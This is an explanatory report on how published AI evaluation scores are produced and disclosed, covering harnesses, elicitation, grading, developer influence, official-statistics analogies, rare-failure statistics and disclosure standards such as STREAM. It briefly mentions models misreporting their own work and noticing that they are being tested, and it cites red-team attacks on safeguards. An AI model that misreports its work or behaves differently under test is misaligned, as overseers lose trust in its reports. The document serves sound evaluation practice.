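# Published AI evaluation results: fitness for purpose and independence from the developer

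## What a published evaluation result is and who makes it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up when someone tries to get round them. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out jobs with many steps. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and publish test scores when they release a new one. Universities, nonprofit groups, testing firms and government institutes also publish scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use the scores to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms that might adopt the system want to know which tasks it could take over.

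A published evaluation result usually consists of just the name of a model, the name of a test and a number. Several people made choices that affected the number, with few settled conventions to follow. In 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were still "only beginning to emerge".

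### One score, from the tasks to the headline

Suppose a headline reads "Model M scores 62% on LedgerFix". The model and the test are invented, but the steps that produce the figure are typical.

LedgerFix is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers can use on many models. Its author writes 500 tasks, each consisting of a small firm's accounts with an error in them. The model has to supply the corrected figure in 380 tasks and explain in writing what went wrong in the other 120. The author also records the right answers and sets the scoring rule, which gives one point for each task solved and none otherwise. These choices determine what the 62% measures, and the same model would score higher if the errors were more obvious.

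An evaluator, the person or body that runs the test, needs access to the model. The evaluator can buy access to a model on public sale, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased one. The evaluator also needs a harness, the software around the model during the test, because a language model by itself only produces text. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of harnesses on medical tasks, divides this software into three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions, and one ends the episode. On LedgerFix, the harness shows the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open a sheet, the harness opens it and adds the contents to what the model sees next, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or has used forty turns. With a limit of ten, the model would run out of turns on some tasks that it could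 otherwise have solved.

Such settings can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 percentage points with no change to the model. *AgentCompass* (2026) presents testing software that separates the benchmark, harness and model, so that a tester can change the harness without changing the tasks.

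Before the scored run, an evaluator may spend days trying to get the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, the British government's AI Security Institute lists its methods: rewording the prompt (the text that the model receives), adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on a particular kind of task, breaking the safeguards that make it refuse, and building better software around it. If the evaluator does too little of this, the score understates what the model can do. Tuning the prompt on the test tasks themselves can overstate it, so the Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. The Institute wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated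 user might.

A person or a program then marks the answers. For the 380 LedgerFix tasks with a single right figure, a script compares the model's figure with the author's and finds 250 correct. Another language model grades the 120 explanations against a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain, and passes 60. The total score is 310 out of 500, or 62%. A laxer rubric that passed 15 more explanations would have raised it to 65%. The AI Security Institute uses language-model graders and calibrates them against marks from human experts. Carro and colleagues add that the grader should ideally not come from the same family as the model under test, because of a bias towards output like its own.

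Someone also pays for the author's time, the computing and the experts who checked the grader. The publisher decides whether and when to release the figure, and how much of the detail above to include. The publisher of the LedgerFix result could just as accurately have announced 66% on the figures and 50% on the explanations, or could have announced nothing.

### The developer's place in the chain

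| Role | What the role settles | How the developer may fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark author | The 500 tasks, the right answers, the scoring rule | Writes a test of its own |
| Model supplier | Which version of the model the evaluator gets, and for how long | Grants access; nobody else can do so for an unreleased model |
| Evaluator | The harness and the elicitation | Runs the test with its own staff |
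| Scorer | Which answers count as solved | Marks the answers or provides the grading model |
| Funder | How much time, labour and computing the test gets | Pays its own staff or an outside firm |
| Publisher | Whether, when and in what form the 62% appears | Prints it in its own release documents |

The producer of a result is the benchmark author, the evaluator and the scorer together. One company can hold every role in the table. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), several large AI companies have published self-evaluations on sensitive content that are often sophisticated in method and commendably open, but the companies are still evaluating themselves.

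A developer can keep much of its influence over an evaluation even when an outsider runs it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading companies largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what is published and how results are interpreted, because they hold the data, logs and model access that testing requires. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for organisations that promote or supply independent evaluation, so they could benefit if this view is accepted. The AI Security Institute has no such commercial interest, but it also lists several requirements for good testing that only a developer can meet, including special versions of the model and enough time before release.

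There are still good reasons to involve the developer in an evaluation. Its staff have usually worked with the model longest and know how to get good performance from it. The Institute asks for regular technical discussions with them before and during testing, and for the results of their internal tests so that it can calibrate its own. Without that help, an outside evaluator may report a score that is too low, which is a worse error than one that is too high when the test is for dangerous abilities.

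Outside groups can also split the roles among themselves. In 2025 an international network of government institutes ran a joint test of AI agents, systems that act through software tools over many steps. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no documentation in the published record of Kenya running a model. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs. A group may write good tasks but lack the means to run them, or to repeat them the following year.

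### Capability and safety evaluations

LedgerFix is a capability evaluation, meaning that it measures what a model can do. Other capability evaluations measure abilities that could cause harm. The AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a "flag" in a target computer system. A program can score the attempt because the model either finds the flag or does not. A high score is evidence of skill in cyber operations, which would appeal to a firm that wants to test its own defences but concern an official worried about attacks.

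A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work. To test safeguards, a tester might send Model M 200 requests for help with a crime, each inside a trick meant to get past the model's training, and count the requests that it fulfils. Testers can also measure propensity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a renamed group of government institutes), describes propensity as how likely a model is to behave or respond in certain ways. A propensity test might count how often a model misreports its own work when nobody has tried to trick it.

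Evaluations of dangerous abilities and evaluations of safeguards may need different versions of a model. To find the full extent of a dangerous ability, the AI Security Institute wants a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse. A tester judging the safeguards needs the version that the public will use. Two results for "Model M" in the same document may therefore come from different versions.

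### Where results appear

A reader is most likely to find a developer's own figures in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. The developer publishes everything in it, including any passage on tests by outsiders. A leaderboard ranks many models on the same benchmark. Its operator may run every model itself or accept scores that developers send in, in which case the developers are the evaluators. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has recorded double-digit percentage-point gaps between the same model's scores in different harnesses.

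Outside evaluators also publish reports. Among the best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models. Most of this work depends on an invitation or a contract from the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what these evaluators may publish.

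Government institutes also publish results. The AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has reported on models from major companies and tested several before release. According to the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that runs models on test data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

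### Two ideas from official statistics

Someone who reads the 62% needs to know whether the figure is good enough for the decision at hand and whether anyone with a stake in it could have shaped it. Government statisticians have dealt with both problems for decades in figures for inflation, employment and population, and they have useful terms for both.

In *What is quality?*, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines the quality of a statistical product as its fitness for purpose, which includes relevance and timeliness, among other things, as well as accuracy. Quality therefore depends on the user. A bookkeeping firm that plans to use Model M as it comes may find a score from an ordinary harness sufficient. A regulator who wants to know the most the model could do for a skilled user cannot rely on that score, however accurate, unless the evaluator also made a serious effort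 at elicitation.

Producer independence means that the people who produce a result are free from the influence of those with a stake in it. Argentina's experience illustrates the harm that can follow when a producer lacks independence, or is even suspected of lacking it. Kroese (2025), in *Instilling Trust through Statistics*, recalls that by 2007 private analysts put the country's inflation at up to three times the official rate. The statistics office lost its credibility, capital left the country and policymaking suffered. For AI, Adan and colleagues ask that evaluators be able to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider.

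Fitness for purpose and independence from the developer don't guarantee each other, since a university team with no ties to any company can write a poor test and a developer can run a careful one.

The rules for statisticians cover both fitness for purpose and independence. The British *Code of Practice for Statistics* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2025) rests on trustworthiness, quality and value. Trustworthiness concerns the integrity of the people and organisations behind a figure, and their freedom from manipulation and undue influence. Quality concerns the data and methods, which should suit the figure's intended uses. Value concerns whether the figure helps its users decide, act or argue. The Code treats all three as necessary, so an honest and well-made statistic still falls short if it helps nobody.

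The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) are ten rules for national statistical agencies. They require agencies to make useful statistics available impartially, to choose methods on strictly professional grounds, and to explain their sources and procedures. They also entitle agencies to comment when others misinterpret or misuse the figures. The UN Statistical Commission first adopted the principles in 1994.

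### Where the analogy is weakest

These principles were not written for AI test scores, so applying them here is an argument by analogy. The British regulator encourages wider use of its Code, which companies may adopt voluntarily. *Think TQV*, a conference paper about the Code's three principles, presents them as a transferable model. Much of the Code transfers easily, such as the duty to explain methods and the rule against withholding a figure because it is unwelcome.

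The analogy between AI evaluators and statistical offices is weakest where independence matters most, in the measurer's relationship with whoever supplies the data. A statistical office calculates inflation from the prices of many sellers, none of whom has much to gain from the national rate. An AI evaluator measures one company's product, through access that the company may control, and a bad result can reduce that company's sales. The sixth UN principle also requires statistical agencies to keep data about individual people and firms strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. They therefore publish totals and averages, whereas an AI result must name the product to be useful.

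Statisticians and evaluators also face pressure from different sources. Statisticians worry most about interference from outside their office, often from the government that funds it, and Kroese's remedy is a law that protects their choice of methods and their freedom to publish. Such a law would do little for an evaluator whom the developer can refuse access. Financial audit is a closer parallel, since an auditor also examines one named company, from that company's own records, and usually for a fee the company pays.

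## Stating what the result will be used for

If quality means fitness for purpose, whether 62% on LedgerFix is a good result depends on what someone plans to use it for. The first step in judging a published score is therefore to state who has to make a decision, what their options are, and what score would change their choice. The question "How good is Model M?" leaves all of this out. A bookkeeping firm might instead plan to let Model M correct clients' accounts unchecked, provided it gets fewer than one in fifty wrong. A score of 62% counts heavily against that plan.

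The decision also determines what kind of test the user should look for. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of an AI report from a US Commerce Department agency, distinguishes evaluations that check a developer's claims from those that apply outside criteria. Checking a claim lends itself to a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law often offers a remedy if the claim is false. But a true claim may still be useless to a particular user. For example, confirming that Model M scores 62% would not help a hospital choose software to read scans.

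### Five questions to ask of a score

The European Union's 2009 regulation on statistics defines the qualities that an official figure should have. The 2017 edition of the accompanying code, to which the European Commission's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) still directs readers, groups them under five principles. Each principle translates into a question about an AI score.

Relevance is the degree to which a statistic meets its users' needs. An AI score is relevant to a decision if the test covers the work or the harm that the decision concerns. *Evaluation by Design*, a chapter of an online book about AI in official statistics, cites a 2025 test on 240 real freelance projects. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept, although the same models scored close to human experts on isolated tasks. Models have improved since then, but the project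 completion rate was the more relevant result for anyone deciding in 2025 whether to replace a freelancer.

The next considerations are accuracy, meaning how far the score might be from the true figure, and reliability, meaning whether a second run would give much the same score. The State Data Agency's *Maximising impact*, a Lithuanian guide to the code, adds that producers should report their errors openly, which for a test score usually means giving a standard error or a range.

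The regulation defines timeliness as the time between an event and the availability of information about it, and punctuality as the delay after a promised date. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so the user should check whether the score applies to the version now on sale and whether it was available before the decision it was meant to inform. For example, a safeguard test that ends a week after a model's release is too late to inform the decision to release it, even if the test was careful.

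Comparability is whether the user can compare this score with another model's or with last year's, and coherence is whether the user can combine it with other results. For instance, a cyber score and a safeguard score from different versions of Model M can't be combined into a profile of one product.

A result is accessible and clear if the user can find it, get at the details and understand them. A school may never find a figure it needs on page 180 of a system card, even if the figure is accurate and relevant.

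These qualities can conflict. A developer can publish on launch day after a few runs, or wait a month and report a more accurate figure, and which is better depends on who needs the result. AI guidance covers only some of the qualities. *Evaluation by Design* maps the 11 quality dimensions of a US federal statistical framework onto NIST's framework for AI risk and finds no counterpart for relevance, timeliness, accessibility or coherence, though it warns that other practitioners may interpret the two documents differently. If the mapping is right, an evaluator who followed only the AI framework could produce a sound result about the wrong work, or produce it too late.

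### What different users need

The table applies the five questions to six kinds of user. The last two columns are judgements about the typical case.

| User | Decision | Costlier error | Dimension that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards | Missing a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard | Timeliness and punctuality: the result must concern the release version and arrive first |
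| Regulator | Whether to permit, restrict or investigate a model | Accepting a score that understates the danger | Accuracy and reliability |
| Public purchaser | Whether to buy a system for a particular service | Buying a system that scores well and fails at the work | Relevance |
| Insurer or investor | What premium to charge, or what price to pay | Underestimating how often costly failures occur | Coherence: the failure rate must combine with figures for usage and losses |
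| Forecaster | How fast to expect abilities to grow | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the models | Comparability over time |
| Member of the public | Whether to use a product, and for what | Trusting an unsafe product after misreading a grade | Accessibility and clarity |

Two users can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same score. A developer loses sales if a false alarm delays a release. A regulator bears little of that cost, so it may prefer a stricter threshold.

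Benchmarks also rarely measure what a public purchaser wants the product to achieve. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, give the example of software that helps doctors choose treatments. A benchmark can show that the software picks out the right patients, but only a comparison with a control group can show whether patients get better, which also depends on how the software fits into the ward's routine and whether doctors follow its advice. A buyer who plans to run such a trial needs a contract that permits it. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI platform. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

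### Benchmarks for the public sector

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, checked how many existing benchmarks for AI agents would suit a public body. They drew their criteria from research on public administration and automation. A suitable benchmark should:

- test connected tasks that together make up a process, since the output of one step in an office is usually the input of the next;
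- use realistic tasks and data;
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal requirements;
- report what the system costs to run;
- report fairness, for example whether it performs equally well for different groups of people.

A keyword search of preprints and conference proceedings found 1,312 papers, and the researchers report analysing 1,304. A language model labelled each one against the criteria. To check the labels, the researchers classified 54 of the papers by hand, with two people on each.

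No benchmark met every criterion. Of the papers, 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness, 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, with one paper reporting both. Only eight benchmarks both tested a process and concerned work specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

The finding that no benchmark qualifies is more reliable than the count of eight. The cost and fairness criteria together eliminate all but one paper, and the language model agreed well with the human labels on both. They agreed poorly on whether a benchmark tested a process: the model labelled 27.3% of the papers in the check as doing so, and the humans 8.8%. The model was stricter than the humans on public-sector relevance, accepting 15.2% of papers where they accepted 23.5%, although Rystrøm and colleagues are reassured that it was generally more lenient. It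 may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks and included some that don't test a process.

The criteria are also demanding. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a general test of whether a model can follow a required document format gives a government office some information. They recommend that officials treat each unmet criterion as a limit on what the score can support. For example, an office that buys a model based on a benchmark with no fairness figures still has to measure fairness itself.

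### Zero failures in 300 attempts

Suppose a tester sends Model M 300 hostile requests and it refuses them all. The tester reports "0 failures in 300 attempts", and many readers will conclude that the safeguard works. Whether it works well enough depends on how many such requests the user expects.

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of hostile requests that would get through in the long run. The chance that 300 independent requests are all blocked is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% if p is 1%. Higher failure rates make that result less likely, so by the usual convention the tester can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Lower rates remain possible, and with a true rate of 0.1%, about 74% of such tests would find no failures.

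The general version of this calculation is the rule of three. After n attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/300, or 1%. Drug safety specialists use this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 50 of the 300 requests were in Kiswahili, the limit for Kiswahili would be about 6%.

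If the failure rate is at the 1% limit, a firm that faces 100 hostile requests a year should expect about 1 failure, and a provider that faces a million should expect about 10,000. The firm may accept that, but the provider can't approve a release on this evidence unless it could tolerate 10,000 failures. To rule out more than 100 failures in a million requests, it would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

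Public test sets are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites of hostile prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none had the roughly 3,000 needed for 0.1%. The largest had 2,100, so even a perfect result on it would not rule out a failure rate of about one in 700 requests.

The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble how the model will be used. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tried each prompt three times on each model. It found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, and a small group of pairs produced most of the failures. One hundred prompts tried three times each therefore give less evidence than 300 different ones, and a test that omits the prompts behind most failures will find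 few or none. The result also depends on the grader, because one that misses half the harmful answers can report no failures when there were a few. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any "zero events" result how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts repeatedly, producing 9,000 outputs per model, and counted failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. A company running a help desk would want the gibberish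 counted, while an official worried about weapons would probably ignore it.

Testing directly for rare failures takes many attempts, so researchers are looking for ways to estimate failure rates with fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples repeatedly from each test query to measure small probabilities of a bad output, then extrapolates to the highest probabilities likely among the far larger number of queries after release. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the failure more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output probabilities, then measures the raised rate and calculates the normal rate from it. It estimates how often a specified failure occurs at a given prompt, so a provider facing a million different requests would still need to know which prompts to expect. Both methods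 use assumptions about how failure rates behave in place of some attempts, and a user should ask how well those assumptions have held up.

### Grades for people who don't read statistics

A school or small business is unlikely to work through any of this. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-and-academic nonprofit MLCommons, gives such users a grade. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules, and the score is the percentage that do.

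The benchmark then compares that score with a reference, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring systems that are small and fairly open. If the reference were 2%, a chatbot with violations in at most 1% of its responses would earn "Very Good", between 1% and 3% "Good", from 3% up to 6% "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, which no system had reached when the paper appeared.

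The overall grade is for people making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system or permit its use. Specialists can consult separate grades for each hazard. For example, a bank might care most about financial advice, and a youth charity about self-harm.

A grade is easy to understand, but it hides the failure rate, which people need for some decisions. At the threshold for "Excellent", a provider facing a million prompts like those in the test would see about 1,000 violations. The lower grades are also relative to the reference. If the reference's violation rate fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stayed at 2% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". Relative grades suit a buyer choosing among today's products, but a forecaster would do better with the underlying percentages.

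The grade is also less definite than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues chose graders that rarely pass a bad response but wrongly flag many good ones, and the resulting margin of error can span several grades. The same bias affects the reference system, which offsets much of the problem. The test also uses single-message prompts and does not adapt them. In a preliminary study for the project, the firm PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. The grade is therefore much better evidence of how a system handles ordinary misuse than of how it handles a determined expert.

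### One result or several

A single headline score cannot serve every user. A school wants a grade, an insurer wants a rate and a forecaster wants a series over time, and a figure designed for one of them may mislead the others.

One drawback of separate results for each user is that they cost more, though how much more depends on the test. *Evaluation by Design* reports API charges of under $100 for a project that classified 6,954 survey questions with three models and built the evaluation into the work. That figure doesn't include staff time. A safeguard test with 30,000 attempts and expert graders would cost far more.

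With more results to choose from, a developer could also advertise only the flattering ones. Ho and colleagues describe similar behaviour by US federal agencies, which learned to choose goals they could be sure of meeting after a 1993 law made them set goals and report on them. Separate measures can also conceal a trade-off. The Social Security Administration set a target of 215 days for initial disability claims and relied on automation to meet it, but its plan included little about how the agency would check the accuracy of the automated tools.

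NTIA suggests a compromise in which every evaluation reports a common core in the same format, with extra modules for particular industries or kinds of model. The core would limit costs and preserve comparisons, but someone would still have to choose the modules. If the evaluator publishes the decision the test is meant to inform, the measures and the passing score before running the test, readers can at least see whether the published results are the ones the evaluator planned to report.

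## Checking that the report discloses enough

Even if a test suits a user's decision, its score may be unusable because the report doesn't explain how the evaluator produced it. A bookkeeping firm that reads only "62% on LedgerFix" can't tell whether the model had ten turns or forty, or whether the evaluator dropped the hardest tasks. A reader should look for ten things in the report.

| Item | What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
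|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and how it differs from the one on release | The score may belong to a weaker model |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether the evaluator tried to get round them | A refusal may pass for inability |
| Harness | Tools, turn limits and other software | The harness alone can move a score by several points |
| Elicitation | Prompts, settings, effort spent, and the tasks used for tuning | The score may be too low, or too high if the evaluator tuned on the scored tasks |
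| Tasks and runs | How many of each, with a margin of error | A lucky run may look like a real ability |
| Scoring | Who or what marked the answers, and how anyone checked the marks | A lax grader raises the score |
| Human baseline | Who took the same test, under what conditions, and how they did | 62% may be better or worse than a bookkeeper would do |
| Exclusions | Tasks and runs left out, and why | The evaluator may have dropped the failures |
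| Who ran it | The evaluator, the funder and their ties to the developer | Someone with a stake may have shaped the result |
| Effect on the decision | What the developer concluded, and what score would have changed its mind | The test may have played no part in the decision |

A gap in the report doesn't show that the score is wrong, but the reader can't rule out the problem in the last column.

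### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for giving the minimum information and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper.

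The first group concerns the threat. The developer must:

- name the ability that the test measures and the threat it bears on, including the type of actor;
- explain whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability;
- give a sample question and answer, with hazardous details blacked out if necessary.

To get full credit on the second point, the developer must also give the score ranges that would settle the matter and say whether it chose them before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence against expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score is only minor evidence of that skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work.

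Nine criteria cover how the test was built and marked. Three apply to every test: the number of questions, the answer format (with any departure from the test author's recommended method), and who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. The other six don't apply to multiple-choice tests. If people marked the answers, the developer must describe the graders, the grading process and how much the graders agreed. If a language model marked them, the developer must identify the model, describe its instructions and disclose whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts or another grading model.

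Three more criteria cover elicitation. The developer must state which versions of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and what it did to get the best performance, including prompts, tools and any extra training. To get full credit for the last criterion, it must give details such as time limits and sampling settings. Switching safeguards off doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. They recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards.

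The developer must report suitable summary figures, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and the results under any other test conditions it tried, or state that it tried none. The best score can matter as much as the average, since one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

The fifth group has five criteria on comparison with people. A developer that uses a human baseline must describe the participants, their scores and their working conditions, such as how long they had and whether they could use the internet. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and offer another point of reference. Comparison with earlier models is a poor substitute, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last even as capabilities reach a dangerous level.

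The last five criteria concern interpretation:

- what the developer concluded about the risk, and what it did as a result;
- what evidence would have overturned that conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand;
- how performance might improve over the next three to six months;
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements about what the results meant.

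McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any STREAM criterion. A badly flawed evaluation can still get full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws. STREAM covers the affiliations of graders and question-writers but has no criterion for who ran the evaluation or who paid for it, so readers who care about independence have to check that separately.

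### Guidance from governments

Two government documents from 2026 apply to a wider range of subjects. NIST's voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for outside evaluators, which built on NIST's work and still linked to the draft.

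The Network's advice agrees with STREAM on most of the basics. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, record the model version and safeguards, describe their elicitation, check a grading model against human judgement and report uncertainty. On several technical points the Network wants more than STREAM does:

- Evaluators should record which provider served the model, because providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities.
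- They should report the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.
- They should keep tuning and scoring tasks separate, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point.
- They should explain how they combined repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in ten tries gets full marks if any success counts, but 10% if the evaluator takes the average.
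- If the model remarks that it seems to be in a test, they should report this with the results.

The Network asks for less than STREAM on other points. It treats a human baseline as useful, whereas a developer following STREAM must supply one or explain its absence. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it has no questions like STREAM's about the release decision. NIST's draft does have a part on analysis and reporting.

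The bigger difference is that much of the Network's advice is about what evaluators should document or retain, such as full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, rather than what they should publish. An evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a report with large gaps. STREAM gives credit only for what readers can see, except for sensitive details that an independent body has vouched for.

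The documents also differ in the tests they cover. NIST's covers AI agents, while the Network's refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents and excludes tests of safeguards and propensity. STREAM excludes expert attempts to break safeguards and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Someone reading safeguard test results can still use the ten-item checklist, but none of the three documents was designed for them.

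### How much developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time and were published before STREAM, which all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of the researchers scored separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

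A test usually needs only one set of grading criteria and one set of baseline criteria, so the maximum was 23 criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on another test. The Opus 4 report reached 11 of 23 on its best-documented test, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best performance on each criterion across all the reports, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met and 8 were fully met. A developer could therefore improve its report considerably by disclosing the same kinds of information its competitors already do.

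The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests in the o3 report, shows how the marking works. The test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about problems with laboratory procedures. The marks below come from applying STREAM's wording to what Reed and colleagues found on six of the criteria.

| Criterion | What the o3 report gave | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Stated that the model picked one answer from several, without discussing the effect on the score | Partly met |
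| Human performance | Gave expert scores | At least partly met |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval | Missing |
| Sample question | None | Missing |
| Elicitation | Too little detail | Missing |
| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | None | Missing |

OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's easier answer format may have hidden the improvement, although OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have cited it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might limit the score.

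Missing baselines can mislead too. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than those. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

Three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about the industry today, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a much broader sample of about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. They looked for the few settings needed to rerun a test, such as the limit on output length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. No result for an AI agent included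 the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

The same study compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. This gap may overstate how little developers disclose, because Reuel and colleagues gathered their data from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and could have missed settings that a developer gave only in a system card. The study is better evidence that scores lose their details as they circulate, which is a good reason to go back to the original report.

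### When a report should leave something out

Some details should stay private. A full account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could help others repeat it. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they were trained on the answers.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible and withhold information selectively. They should always disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They may withhold hazardous test data, attack methods, and questions that could contaminate later training.

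How much evaluators withhold depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may get full details of a weakness in order to fix it. ISED suggests that instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, evaluators publish a description of how they made and validated it, possibly with synthetic examples.

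To detect contamination, ISED proposes keeping some questions secret and comparing the model's scores on the secret and public questions. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest that the model had been trained on them. ISED doesn't specify how many questions to keep secret. Developers can use public questions to generate similar training material, so keeping only a few secret does little good. Keeping most of them secret protects the test better, but then outsiders can't check the secret ones for mistakes.

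It is also unclear who should decide what is too dangerous to publish. ISED leaves this to the evaluator, who may be the developer. A developer could cite safety to hide a weak method, and the public would have no way to tell. The same problem arises when a developer can redact an outsider's report.

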